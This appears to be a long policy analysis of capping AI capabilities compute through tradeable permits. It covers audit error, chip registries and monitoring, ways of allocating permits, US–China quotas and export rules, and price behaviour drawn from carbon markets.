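In their August 2026 proposals for US regulation, Lifland and colleagues try to avoid drawing the boundary. A company would devote at least 70% of its compute to customers and at least 25% to safety research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. An auditor would check mainly that the company published the work. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor. But companies might then keep their best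 algorithms out of the safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to their real systems. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start the safety minimum at about 5% and raise it only if the arrangement seemed to work.

A permit scheme could require a permit for every GPU-hour that a company can't show it used for customers or published safety research. The company would have to prove its exemptions, so the regulator wouldn't have to prove that a project improved capabilities. But unpublished research would use up permits even if it were purely about safety.

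IFP has proposed a narrower boundary, around particular kinds of automated AI research that seem likely to pose severe risks. If such research crossed a threshold, policy would encourage companies to move compute and staff to other uses, such as running models and developing applications. Fewer projects would need classifying, but the regulator would have to know in advance which kinds of research were dangerous.

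Wherever the boundary lies, companies can game their disclosures. Some might lie, but companies could also distort the figures without meaning to deceive anyone, by repeatedly resolving doubtful cases in their own favour. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* raises a more fundamental objection, that totals such as the FLOP used to train a model or the split between training and running models carry too little information to expose secret AI development, so inspectors need reliable evidence about individual jobs. The argument is based on the hardest case, in which two hostile states are checking each other. A domestic regulator with legal powers and whistleblowers could manage with less, but an auditor could hardly confirm even the totals without job records like those in Larsen and Dean's logs.

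### The 15% limit and the one-year delay

The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean estimate assumes that companies limit capabilities R&D to 15% of their compute from January 2027. In a forum post, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, also describe the limit as a percentage of compute. The percentage appears to refer to everything the company has, including idle chips. Larsen and Dean's example of a company with no limit has these shares:

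| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that the company later trains on | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

These figures add up to 100% only if idle chips are included. Larsen and Dean appear to count the 2% as capabilities compute too, since their summary gives this company's capabilities share as 66%. Cutting that share to 15% would remove 77% of the company's capabilities compute. Because idle chips also increase the allowance, 15% of the total would be about 16% of the compute in use.

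Larsen and Dean have little confidence in any single detail of the proposal. Their estimate of the delay also depends on when the intelligence explosion would otherwise have come, and on companies keeping to the limit.

Greenblatt's formula offers a crude check. If capabilities compute falls from 66% to 15% of the company's total and research labour stays the same, software progress slows to 51% of its former speed, and a milestone one year away takes just under two. If AI does all the research and runs on the same restricted compute, labour falls in proportion to compute, progress slows to 23%, and the same milestone takes 4.4 years. The formula therefore gives a one-year delay for an explosion about a year away if human researchers do the work, or three to four months away if AI does it. Both calculations hold the company's total compute fixed and consider only software progress.

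Research outside the limit could also advance capabilities. In modelling their own proposal, Lifland and colleagues assumed that a 25% allocation to safety research would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% spent on capabilities directly. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company that has shifted its compute, other R&D takes 11%. If that R&D advanced capabilities at the same one-fifth rate, a 15% limit would work like one of about 17%.

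The main alternative to this limit is a deployment lag, which would restrict companies to models several months old for their AI research. elifland and romeo think the compute limit is about as good or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two, because the limit slows progress immediately and the lag has longer-term benefits. A lag offers much less to trade, since a company either waits the required time or does not.

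### Making a percentage tradeable

Companies can't trade percentage points directly, because a point represents more compute at a large company than at a small one. Suppose one company has 2 million H100-equivalents, another has 200,000, and each may use 15% of its compute for capabilities R&D. Their limits are then 300,000 and 30,000. If the small company sells five points to the large one, it gives up 10,000 H100-equivalents and the large company gains 100,000. The total they may use for capabilities R&D rises by 27%, from 330,000 to 420,000, although the average of the two percentages is still 15%.

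The regulator can prevent this by converting each percentage into H100-hours before trading starts. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the large company's 15% becomes permits for about 2.6 billion H100-hours and the small company's 15% becomes permits for about 260 million. Each permit then covers the same amount of computing whoever holds it, so a sale leaves the total unchanged.

Converting the percentage into permits also forces the regulator to decide whether the number of permits should grow as companies buy chips. Under a plain 15% limit, a company that doubles its chips may double its capabilities R&D. The company in Larsen and Dean's example would return to its original amount of capabilities compute once its total compute had grown 4.4-fold, which takes a little over two years if it doubles every year. The tradeable version would have the same problem if the regulator issued permits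 for 15 more chips whenever a company bought 100. If the regulator instead fixed the number of permits in advance, based on the chips companies had on a past date, capabilities compute would stop growing. That policy is much stricter than the one Larsen and Dean assessed, so their one-year estimate would no longer apply.

### What a 6% error would mean

Larsen and Dean think the basic reporting procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to understate their capabilities work. They argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. That figure is a forecast, and no company appears to have gone through such an audit yet.

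The 6% could be a share of all the company's compute or of the figure it reports. In the first case, a company that reports 15% could actually be using up to 21%, which is 40% more than the limit allows. In the second, it could be using up to 15.9%. The first reading seems more natural, because the categories in the disclosures are all shares of total compute. It is also the more cautious one for a regulator to plan around.

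| | 6 points of all compute | 6% of the reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest real share when a company reports 15% | 21% | 15.9% |
| Excess, for a company with 2 million H100-equivalents | 120,000 | 18,000 |
| FLOP the excess could perform in a year | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Extra speed of software progress, with labour unchanged | 16% | 3% |
| Limit on reported use that would guarantee a true 15% | 9% | About 14.2% |

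On the six-point reading, the excess would be enough each year for one and a half training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. The regulator could set the reported limit at 9% to be safe, but an honest company with accurate records would then lose six points of research it was entitled to do.

Errors in both directions would partly cancel out across companies, but errors caused by pressure to understate use would all be in the same direction, giving companies the equivalent of free extra permits. If every company exceeded its limit by six percentage points, the industry would be doing 40% more capabilities computing than the cap allowed, even though its reported use matched its permits. The permit price would also be too low, because companies that understated their use would buy fewer permits.

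### Registries, inspections and meters today

Company records need something physical to check them against. Ansari reviewed 20 possible mechanisms in April 2026 and rated each as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering work but no new science), requiring research and development, or speculative. The ratings come from the published literature, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The mechanisms most relevant to permits are these:

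| Mechanism | Rating | What it would show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Deployable now | GPU-hours for each customer | Chips that developers run themselves |
| Data-centre inspection | Deployable now | The number and type of chips | What happens between visits |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now, for rough detection | The approximate scale of computing at a site | Whether the computing is AI |
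| Chip registry | Near-term | Who has each chip, from factory to disposal | Chips sold before the registry began |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Roughly where a chip is | Which building it is in |
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D | The FLOP each chip performs | No working prototype |

A chip registry gives each chip an identity and records every change of owner or location. Few companies would need to report new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They expect tracking of new chips to keep working even if dangerous AI comes to need far less compute than it does today.

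Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has located hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. If each performed like an H100, those chips could complete about twelve training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

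With a complete registry, an auditor could compare the hours available with the hours in the company's log. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 876 million H100-hours a year. If its log shows 800 million hours of work and 60 million idle, then 16 million hours, or 1.8%, are missing. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in much the same way. The comparison would help with Lifland's question about hidden use, but it wouldn't reveal whether the company had mislabelled capabilities research as other work.

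Data-centre inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Ansari also cites work which found that the strictest level of AI auditing is not yet feasible. That level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

Tools for checking a chip's location may reach the market soon. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports on an Nvidia tracking tool meant to help combat chip smuggling, though the company had not given a start date. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is often enough to show whether a chip is in the right country, but not whether it is in the data centre where it is registered.

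Governments may soon get better figures on power use as well. In November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centres of one megawatt or more. The survey would cover about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). One megawatt can power about 1,000 H100s. To convert megawatts to compute, though, a regulator has to know which chips a site contains. When Epoch AI converted OpenAI's power use into chips, it had to assume that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia was selling.

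On-chip metering would measure use directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but they were designed for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against anyone determined to cheat. A more secure design would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. Another would spread thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Ansari suggests the existing counters for domestic rules that companies are willing to follow, and the enclosed processor for international agreements. By an estimate Ansari cites, leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and spreading them widely enough would take another four years. Counting from April 2026, secure meters would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034, too late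 to support a limit that starts in January 2027.

For now, outsiders can find only fairly large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a facility can be before each detection method fails. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. Even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if its operator deliberately hides it. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. Three of the international agreements Koopmanschap and Barten review would start regulating clusters at processing speeds equal to 16, about 100 and about 1,000 H100s, all well below what satellites can reliably find.

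How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the scheme's aim. For a company with 2 million H100-equivalents, a cluster of 10,000 would barely affect the permit accounts, because it is 0.5% of the company's compute, far less than the audit error. But the cluster could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months, which could be enough to train a highly capable model. Anthropic reportedly used no more than that to train most of its 2026 Claude models.

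New techniques could make inspections more informative. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current flowing to a GPU to check whether it was doing the work its operator had declared. A detector fitted only to permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing prohibited training, and continuous monitoring produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate detectors on 100,000 GPUs would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a large data centre would need a far lower rate or a way to combine the signals.

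Larger verification systems are at an earlier stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents a design that still needs criticism on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down, because the tools that would let them keep running safely under inspection are not ready. A domestic permit market could start sooner with billing records, company logs and inspections, as long as it counted GPU-hours. If it counted capabilities R&D, measuring electrical current would do little to help classify the work, because both capabilities R&D and the work outside the limit include training and running models.

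## Who would get the first permits?

Before developers can trade permits, a regulator has to give them away or sell them. Bornstein and Bedi would give them away according to a benchmark, while Plan A would auction them. A regulator could also give out free permits in proportion to past use, which is called grandfathering, or give every developer an equal share.

### Four ways to divide one cap

Suppose the cap is 9 billion H100-hours a year, each permit covers one hour, and permits trade at $1. A large incumbent used 8 billion hours in the baseline year, the past year the regulator uses to measure each company. A rival used 2 billion and has grown quickly since. A newcomer used none. After trading, the incumbent uses 5 billion hours, the rival 3 billion and the newcomer 1 billion.

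Bornstein and Bedi write the grandfathering rule as

A = γ × H

where A is a company's permits, H is its past use, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the regulator lowers over time. The three developers used 10 billion hours in total, so a cap of 9 billion makes γ 0.9. The incumbent gets 7.2 billion permits, the rival 1.8 billion and the newcomer none.

Under benchmarking, a company's permits equal its output multiplied by a standard efficiency rate. California has set such rates at 90% of average efficiency, while other benchmarks use the best 10% of producers. Suppose last year's output earns the incumbent 5 billion permits and the rival 4 billion. The rival does much better than under grandfathering because it gets more output from each hour and the regulator counts its recent growth.

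| | Incumbent | Rival | Newcomer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours used after trading | 5 billion | 3 billion | 1 billion | |
| Grandfathering | Gains $2.2 billion | Pays $1.2 billion | Pays $1 billion | Nothing |
| Benchmarking | Neither pays nor gains | Gains $1 billion | Pays $1 billion | Nothing |
| Equal shares | Pays $2 billion | Neither pays nor gains | Gains $2 billion | Nothing |
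| Auction | Pays $5 billion | Pays $3 billion | Pays $1 billion | Gains $9 billion |

The newcomer pays $1 billion under an auction, grandfathering or benchmarking, even though permits are supposed to be free under the last two. An auction also makes its competitors pay, whereas free permits mainly help companies already in the market.

Bornstein and Bedi reject equal shares as unfair to a company like OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users and would get no more permits than a small company such as Harvey AI. They expect leading companies to respond by serving fewer people. In the example, though, the incumbent buys the 2 billion permits it lacks from the newcomer and uses as much compute as under the other methods. This costs the incumbent money, but it can keep serving all its customers as long as the newcomer is willing to sell.

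A more practical difficulty is deciding who counts as a developer. If the incumbent split itself into three companies, the regulator would divide the cap five ways, and the incumbent's share would rise from 3 billion permits to 5.4 billion. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count companies with the same owner as a single developer.

### Why the first owner might not matter

The hours in the table's top row are the same for all four methods because of a result that goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if people can bargain freely, who first owns a right does not affect whether it ends up where it is most valuable. David Montgomery proved a related result for pollution permits in 1972.

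Let V(x) be the value a developer gets from using x permits, after paying for the chips and electricity. If it receives F permits free and the price is p, its profit is

V(x) − p(x − F)

A developer's free permits add pF to its profit however many permits it uses, so, as in Bornstein and Bedi's model, they don't affect its choice of x. It keeps using permits until one more is worth exactly p to it. Every developer does this, so the cap and the values developers place on compute determine both the price and each developer's use.

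Hahn and Stavins (2012), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property. They consider it politically important because a government can set the cap and then let legislators win support by giving permits to various interests, without raising the total cost or weakening the cap. In AI, a government could use free permits to win over the leading developers and still achieve the same reduction in compute.

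### Where the result breaks down

The result depends on several conditions, and some of them look doubtful for a handful of AI developers.

For independence to hold, no developer can be large enough to influence the price. This condition probably fails for frontier AI. In an article for VoxEU, Hahn and Stavins describe market power as an obvious way for independence to fail. The incumbent in the example receives 80% of the permits under grandfathering, and it might sell fewer than 2.2 billion to keep the price high. Its competitors would then have less compute than they would have had under an auction.

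Developers must also care only about the profit from their own compute and permits. A steelmaker loses little when a competitor buys a few more carbon permits, but an AI developer that sells permits to a competitor may help it train a better model. Suppose a permit would earn a rival $1 and the incumbent 70 cents, but the incumbent expects to lose 50 cents if the rival uses it. The incumbent won't sell for less than $1.20, which is more than the permit is worth to the rival. If the rival had received the permit first, the incumbent could have bought it for between $1 and $1.20. The incumbent ends up with the permit either way, so trade no longer moves compute to the developer that can use it most profitably.

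Buyers also need to be able to raise money. In a textbook market, a newcomer with an excellent plan could borrow $1 billion, but real lenders may doubt the plan, and the newcomer can't offer a finished model as security. If they won't lend, it would use fewer permits than the result predicts. Free permits would help because it could use them without borrowing.

The number of permits a developer receives must not depend on what it does later. A one-off allocation based on past use meets this condition, but Bornstein and Bedi's benchmark does not if companies earn more permits by computing more.

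Trading must also be cheap, and the rules must treat all developers alike. Trading costs would probably be low, because a few developers would be exchanging large blocks of identical permits. However, a large order could reveal that a developer is preparing a training run. Equal treatment is less certain if the developers are based in several countries, each with its own export rules and security laws.

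When Hahn and Stavins compared the theory with existing permit markets, they found support for independence in some markets but not all. A market in smog-forming pollution around Los Angeles offers a particularly clean test, because its regulator randomly assigned factories and power plants to two permit cycles. This gave otherwise similar plants different numbers of permits at a given time. The economists Meredith Fowlie and Jeffrey Perloff found no sign that these differences changed how much the plants polluted. Their result is weak evidence for a market with five or six AI developers, however, because the Los Angeles market had hundreds of plants, and few of them had any reason to keep permits away from a competitor.

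### Windfalls from free permits

Even if the independence result holds perfectly, the choice of method still determines who gets the money. In the example, suppose the incumbent would use 8 billion hours again this year without a cap, and has to give up 3 billion of them. If those hours range in value from almost nothing to $1, and average about 50 cents, it loses $1.5 billion. Under grandfathering it also sells $2.2 billion of permits, which leaves it $700 million better off than with no cap. It would break even with 6.5 billion free permits instead of 7.2 billion.

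A developer that receives free permits may gain even more by raising its prices. Every permit it uses is one it can't sell, so it has a reason to charge customers for the permit even though it paid nothing. After 2005, European power companies received most of their carbon permits free but still added much of the permits' market value to electricity prices. Since 2013, the EU has made most of these companies buy their permits.

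AI developers might find it harder to pass the cost on to customers, who can switch to a foreign model more easily than to a foreign power station. But if the cap was meant to slow AI, any windfall would matter more than it did in electricity, because a developer could use it to hire more researchers and look for ways to get more capability out of each permit. A power company could pay its windfall to shareholders with little effect on the climate.

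### The rush before a baseline year

Grandfathering also gives developers a reason to use more compute before the cap begins. Suppose the regulator announces that next year's use will determine everyone's permits for the following five years. At a permit price of $1 and a 10% annual discount rate, one permit a year for five years is worth about $3.79.

An extra hour in the baseline year does not earn the same reward for everyone. The total is fixed, so a large developer's extra permits come partly out of the permits it would have received anyway. If s is a developer's share of total use in the baseline year, one more hour earns it about

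0.9 × (1 − s)

permits a year. A newcomer with almost no share gets 0.9 permits a year, worth $3.41 over the five years. The rival, with 20%, gets 0.72 permits worth $2.73, while the incumbent, with 80%, gets only 0.18 permits worth 68 cents. If an hour on an H100 costs $2.50, the newcomer and the rival could make money by running chips on useless work. The incumbent could not.

A regulator can prevent this by choosing a baseline year that ended before anyone expected a cap. That works fairly well for cement plants, whose output changes slowly. In AI it would penalize developers that grew recently, because even a year-old baseline can be far out of date when a chip supplier's shipments double in a quarter. If the incumbent used 4 billion hours in an earlier year and the rival used 500 million, the rival would get 1 billion permits rather than 1.8 billion. To avoid both problems, a regulator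 could allocate only a small part of the cap based on recent use and auction the rest.

### Room for newcomers

Allocating permits by benchmarks or past use gives nothing to a company that has just started. To remedy this, the regulator could hold back part of the cap for new companies as a newcomers' reserve. Between 2013 and 2020, the EU reserved 5% of its carbon permits for new plants and large expansions.

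In the example, a 5% reserve contains 450 million permits. If the newcomer gets all of them, it still has to buy 550 million. If three such newcomers split the reserve equally, each gets 150 million and has to buy 850 million. A reserve suitable for an industry with hundreds of plants may be too small for frontier AI, where one serious newcomer could need a ninth of the whole cap.

The regulator also has to decide which companies count as new. A steel plant is easy to recognise, but an AI company may consist of a few researchers with rented chips, and an established developer could create such a company to claim free permits. A genuine newcomer might also make more money by selling its permits than by using them. The regulator could ban newcomers from selling permits for a year, but then some permits might go unused while other developers needed them.

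A simpler approach is to exempt small users. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the US export rule of that name from January 2025 would have let a company in a restricted country buy up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence and without counting them towards the country's limit. If 100 companies each ran that many chips all year, they would use about 1.5 billion H100-hours, a sixth of the cap in the example. Exemptions would add this compute on top of the cap, whereas a reserve sets aside permits from within it.

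### Dividing a cap between countries

Countries have to divide an international cap among themselves before any of them can give permits to developers. The obvious rules for doing this favour different countries. The table shows how the United States and China would split a cap by population, by the size of their economies in 2025, or by estimated compute in early 2025. The compute estimates are from Epoch AI, as cited in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026).

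| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Past use of compute | 84% | 16% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% |
| Population | 20% | 80% |
| Size of economy, at market exchange rates | 61% | 39% |
| Size of economy, adjusted for local prices | 43% | 57% |

If the two sides compromised by dividing permits according to the size of their economies, their choice of exchange rate would decide who gets the larger share.

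*Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, largely supports Plan A but sees no Schelling point for balancing the interests of the United States and China. A Schelling point is an outcome people can settle on because each expects the others to find it obvious. The concern is mainly about Plan A's limit on robots, where China is ahead. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on the robots each country already has. The reviewer also expects disputes over what counts as a robot, worries that the negotiations could delay the whole plan, and suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two.

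The positions are reversed for compute. The United States is ahead, so dividing permits by past use would benefit it, and China would have reason to object. A deal covering both robots and compute might be easier to negotiate, because each country could keep its lead. But each could equally object to the other's lead.

Plan A's growth limit involves a similar choice. If every country may increase its compute fourfold each year, a country that starts with five times as much as another will always be allowed five times as much. An equal growth rate therefore allocates the cap in proportion to past use, even though it sounds neutral.

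Trade could correct a bad initial division of permits between companies, but it would do less to correct one between rival powers. The United States would be very unlikely to sell China permits to build more AI, even at a price well above their value to American companies, and China would probably be just as reluctant. The initial division between the two countries could therefore be close to the final one, so it deserves more debate than the division between developers.

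### Country limits in US export rules

The nearest precedents for national quotas are two US export rules, neither of which let countries trade their quotas. The AI Diffusion Framework put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and chip-making countries could import advanced chips without a limit, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could import almost none. Most other countries would each have had a quota of 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027.

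This gave equal amounts to countries of very different sizes. India would have had about one H100 for every 29,000 people, and Singapore one for every 120. According to CSIS, Malaysia had the most to lose. It planned about 3,500 megawatts of data centres by 2027, while 50,000 H100s need only about 50 megawatts. Approved American cloud companies could have built some of that capacity under separate limits.

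The framework made exceptions for trusted companies. A company from a middle-tier country that met strict security requirements could have built up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. These larger quotas for safer companies resemble Christoph's risk multiplier, but "safer" here mostly meant less likely to let chips or models reach China.

The United States wanted to keep each middle-tier country at least a generation behind the frontier. If these countries could have traded their compute limits, one of them could have collected enough chips to catch up. Yemen, for example, might have sold its whole share to Malaysia, which would probably have benefited both without changing the total. Limiting where compute goes therefore requires different rules from limiting the total amount.

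CSIS warned that ambitious countries would resent being told they could not compete, even if they had little chance of winning, and might build their own alternatives or turn to open models from China. This was never tested, because in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it.

The other precedent is a US rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect on January 15, ended the presumption that the government would refuse these sales, and the government now considers each application separately. The exporter must certify, among other things, that its total shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of its shipments of that chip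 to customers in the United States.

CNAS estimated that this would let China buy 850,000 H200s, half as many as American customers had bought. Nvidia had sold about 2 million, perhaps 85% of them (1.7 million) to American customers. Adding a similar chip from AMD raises the limit to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If the government also allowed every weaker chip that the rule covers, the limit would rise to 2.3 million.

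Because the rule sets China's limit as a percentage of American purchases of the same chip, the limit rises whenever Americans buy more. The H200 limit has nearly stopped rising because American buyers have moved to newer models. The limit is also less firm than a cap should be because, as CNAS points out, the administration can change the rule or approve extra sales at any time.

US officials divide the permitted chips among Chinese companies by approving or rejecting individual licences. The US government approved about 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Companies had asked to export 3.4 million, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports, so officials approved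 about a quarter. The approved total is close to CNAS's estimate of the limit, but it may include weaker chips, and the approvals began before the rule took effect.

A licence to buy scarce chips is valuable, much like a free permit. The US government takes part of that value through a 25% tariff on the H200 and AMD's equivalent chip. It collects the tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. An auction would have set the fee and allocated the chips according to buyers' bids.

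China's government also limits H200 imports, approving them case by case, and the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent by August 2026. Each company's American licences were understood to cover up to 100,000 H200s, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. A generous quota would do little for China, because its government would rather develop a domestic chip industry.

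An international permit scheme would also need a rule for whose quota covers chips kept abroad. A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia could count towards China's limit or Malaysia's. Quartz (2026) reported that American licensing requirements depend on where a company is headquartered, so they also apply to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Every country in the scheme would need to use the same rule, because if China counted data centres by location and Malaysia counted them by ownership, neither country would need permits for this one.

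## How would trading set a price and move compute between developers?

Trading can begin as soon as two developers value an extra unit of compute differently, no matter who gets the first permits. In carbon markets, the price of a permit has swung between almost nothing and more than €100.

### Three labs and one price

Suppose three labs, A, B and C, share a cap of 120 units of compute, where a unit might be 10 million GPU-hours. Each lab does its most valuable work first, so every extra unit is worth less than the one before. To a lab already using x units, one more is worth this much, after it has paid for chips and electricity:

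- A: 100 − x
- B: 80 − x
- C: 60 − x

Without a cap, each lab would keep using more compute until another unit was worth nothing to it. The labs would use 100, 80 and 60 units, or 240 in total, so the cap halves their combined use.

An equal split gives each lab 40 permits. One more permit is then worth 60 to A, 40 to B and 20 to C, so A and C both gain if C sells A a permit at any price between 20 and 60. Each sale lowers the value of another permit to A and raises it to C. They stop after 20 permits, when one more is worth 40 to each of them. It is also worth 40 to B, so B has no reason to trade.

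The total value a lab gets from its compute is the sum of what each unit is worth to it. For example, the value of each additional unit to lab A falls steadily from 100 to 60 over its first 40 units, so those units are worth 80 on average and 3,200 in total.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits received | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Value without trade | 3,200 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 7,200 |
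| Use after trade | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Value of that use | 4,200 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 7,600 |
| Permit trades, at a price of 40 | Pays 800 | None | Receives 800 | |
| Gain from trade | 200 | 0 | 200 | 400 |

With no cap, the labs' compute would be worth 10,000. The cap reduces that value by 2,800 without trade and by 2,400 with it, so trade avoids a seventh of the loss. Trade helps only because the labs value compute differently. If all three valued it identically, equal quotas would already be the best division and nobody would trade.

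This is an example of the equilibrium in Montgomery's *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972). At a price p, each lab stops when one more unit is worth p to it. A therefore uses 100 − p units, B uses 80 − p and C uses 60 − p, and the total must equal the cap:

(100 − p) + (80 − p) + (60 − p) = 120

which gives p = 40. As in Dales's original scheme, the regulator needs to know only the cap. That is useful in AI, where a developer would be reluctant to tell anyone what another million GPU-hours of research is worth to it.

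### When the cap tightens or demand jumps

In the same equation, the price is a third of the gap between the 240 units the labs want and the number the cap allows, so it rises as the cap tightens. This holds as long as all three labs use some compute.

| Change | Price | A uses | B uses | C uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: cap of 120 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| The regulator cuts the cap to 90 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
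| The regulator cuts the cap to 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| A breakthrough makes every unit worth 30 more to all three labs | 70 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| A breakthrough makes every unit worth 60 more to A alone | 60 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| All three labs can do their existing work with half the compute | 0 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

A breakthrough shared by all the labs raises the price by the full value of the breakthrough but moves no compute, because every lab wants more and none can get it. If only A has the breakthrough, 40 units of compute move to A. C stops using compute and sells its 40 permits for 2,400, more than the 1,800 it was getting from its remaining compute and permit sales combined. Total use stays at 120 in both cases.

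The last row of the table also shows a breakthrough, but this one makes the permits worthless. If the labs have a fixed amount of work and a better algorithm halves the compute it takes, they want only 120 units in total, which is the cap. In practice they would probably find more work to do. An AI agent that costs half as much to run may be worth using for ten times as many jobs, in which case the permit price would rise.

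A factory that learns to make the same steel with less coal usually needs fewer carbon permits, but an AI developer that learns to get more from each GPU-hour may want fewer GPU-hours or many more. Even a regulator that correctly predicted the next advance in software could therefore be wrong about whether the price of quotas would rise or fall.

### Why permit prices swing

When the price of wheat rises, farmers plant more, which brings the price back down. A regulator with a fixed cap does not issue more permits when the price rises, so any change in demand changes the price, and demand for permits is hard to forecast. Brattle (2009) made this criticism of a US Senate bill to limit carbon emissions. The bill set neither a minimum nor a maximum permit price, so prices would probably have been highly variable.

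Some markets limit how far prices can move. California's carbon market opened in 2013 with a price floor of $10.50 a tonne, which rises each year by 5% plus inflation. The state sells permits at quarterly auctions and refuses bids below the floor. It also keeps a reserve of permits, about 5% of the total for 2013 to 2020, to sell if the price reaches $40 or more.

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, 2019) used only information available before the market opened to estimate where the price would settle. It found a less than 1% chance that the price would fall between those limits, a 95% chance that it would sit at the floor, and a 4% chance that it would reach the reserve's selling prices or go higher. For a version of the market that ran to 2030 with a tighter cap, the chance of a price in between was still only 20%.

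These odds are modelled for one market and don't measure how often permit markets in general hit their limits. The forecast held up in California, where the price stayed at or very near the floor for the first five years. Borenstein and colleagues think other carbon markets probably have the same problem.

Their explanation has two parts. First, emissions depend on economic growth, the weather, and other climate rules, such as fuel-economy standards, that apply regardless of the permit price. California expected such rules to deliver 63% of its reductions. Second, permit prices that voters will tolerate change emissions only a little. If emissions turn out slightly lower than the regulator expected, the price would have to fall a long way before companies emitted enough to use up the permits, but it reaches the price floor first.

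The three labs show how easily this could happen in AI. Suppose the regulator sets a floor of 20 and a ceiling of 60, and a change in demand alters the value of compute by the same amount at every lab. The price then stays between the limits only if the labs want between 180 and 300 units, within 25% of the 240 that the regulator expected. If the regulator had forecast that demand would quadruple over two years, the price would be at the floor if demand only tripled and at the ceiling if it grew fivefold.

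Developers may respond to prices faster than power companies do, since a lab can cancel a low-value experiment in a day and a power company may need years to replace a coal plant. A stronger response would keep prices steadier. But nobody has yet had to buy a compute permit, so there are no data on how much compute use would fall at a given price.

Borenstein and colleagues point out that extreme prices do not stop a permit market from working, although they tempt politicians to intervene. If the price in a scheme to slow AI sat at the floor, the cap would barely be restraining anyone. A very high price would be a sign that the cap was working, though developers would complain about the cost.

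### Two price crashes in Europe

The EU's carbon market began without a floor or a ceiling, and its price collapsed twice.

| Date | Price per tonne | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | About €30 | Companies expected permits to be scarce |
| Late 2007 | A few cents | Data showed a surplus, and the permits were about to expire |
| Mid-2008 | Nearly €30 | A new phase had begun with a tighter cap |
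| 2013 | Below €4 | Recession had cut emissions and left a large surplus |
| January 2018 | Just under €9 | The EU had agreed to remove surplus permits faster |
| End of 2018 | About €25 | The removals were about to start |
| February 2023 | Just over €100 | The EU had tightened the cap again |

In the first phase of the EU's emissions trading system, from 2005 to 2007, governments had to decide how many permits to issue before they had reliable figures for what companies emitted. When they published the first audited figures, for 2005, in the spring of 2006, companies discovered that they had more permits than they needed. The price fell by more than half within weeks. The EU did not let companies carry these permits into the second phase, so spare permits would become worthless when the first phase ended.

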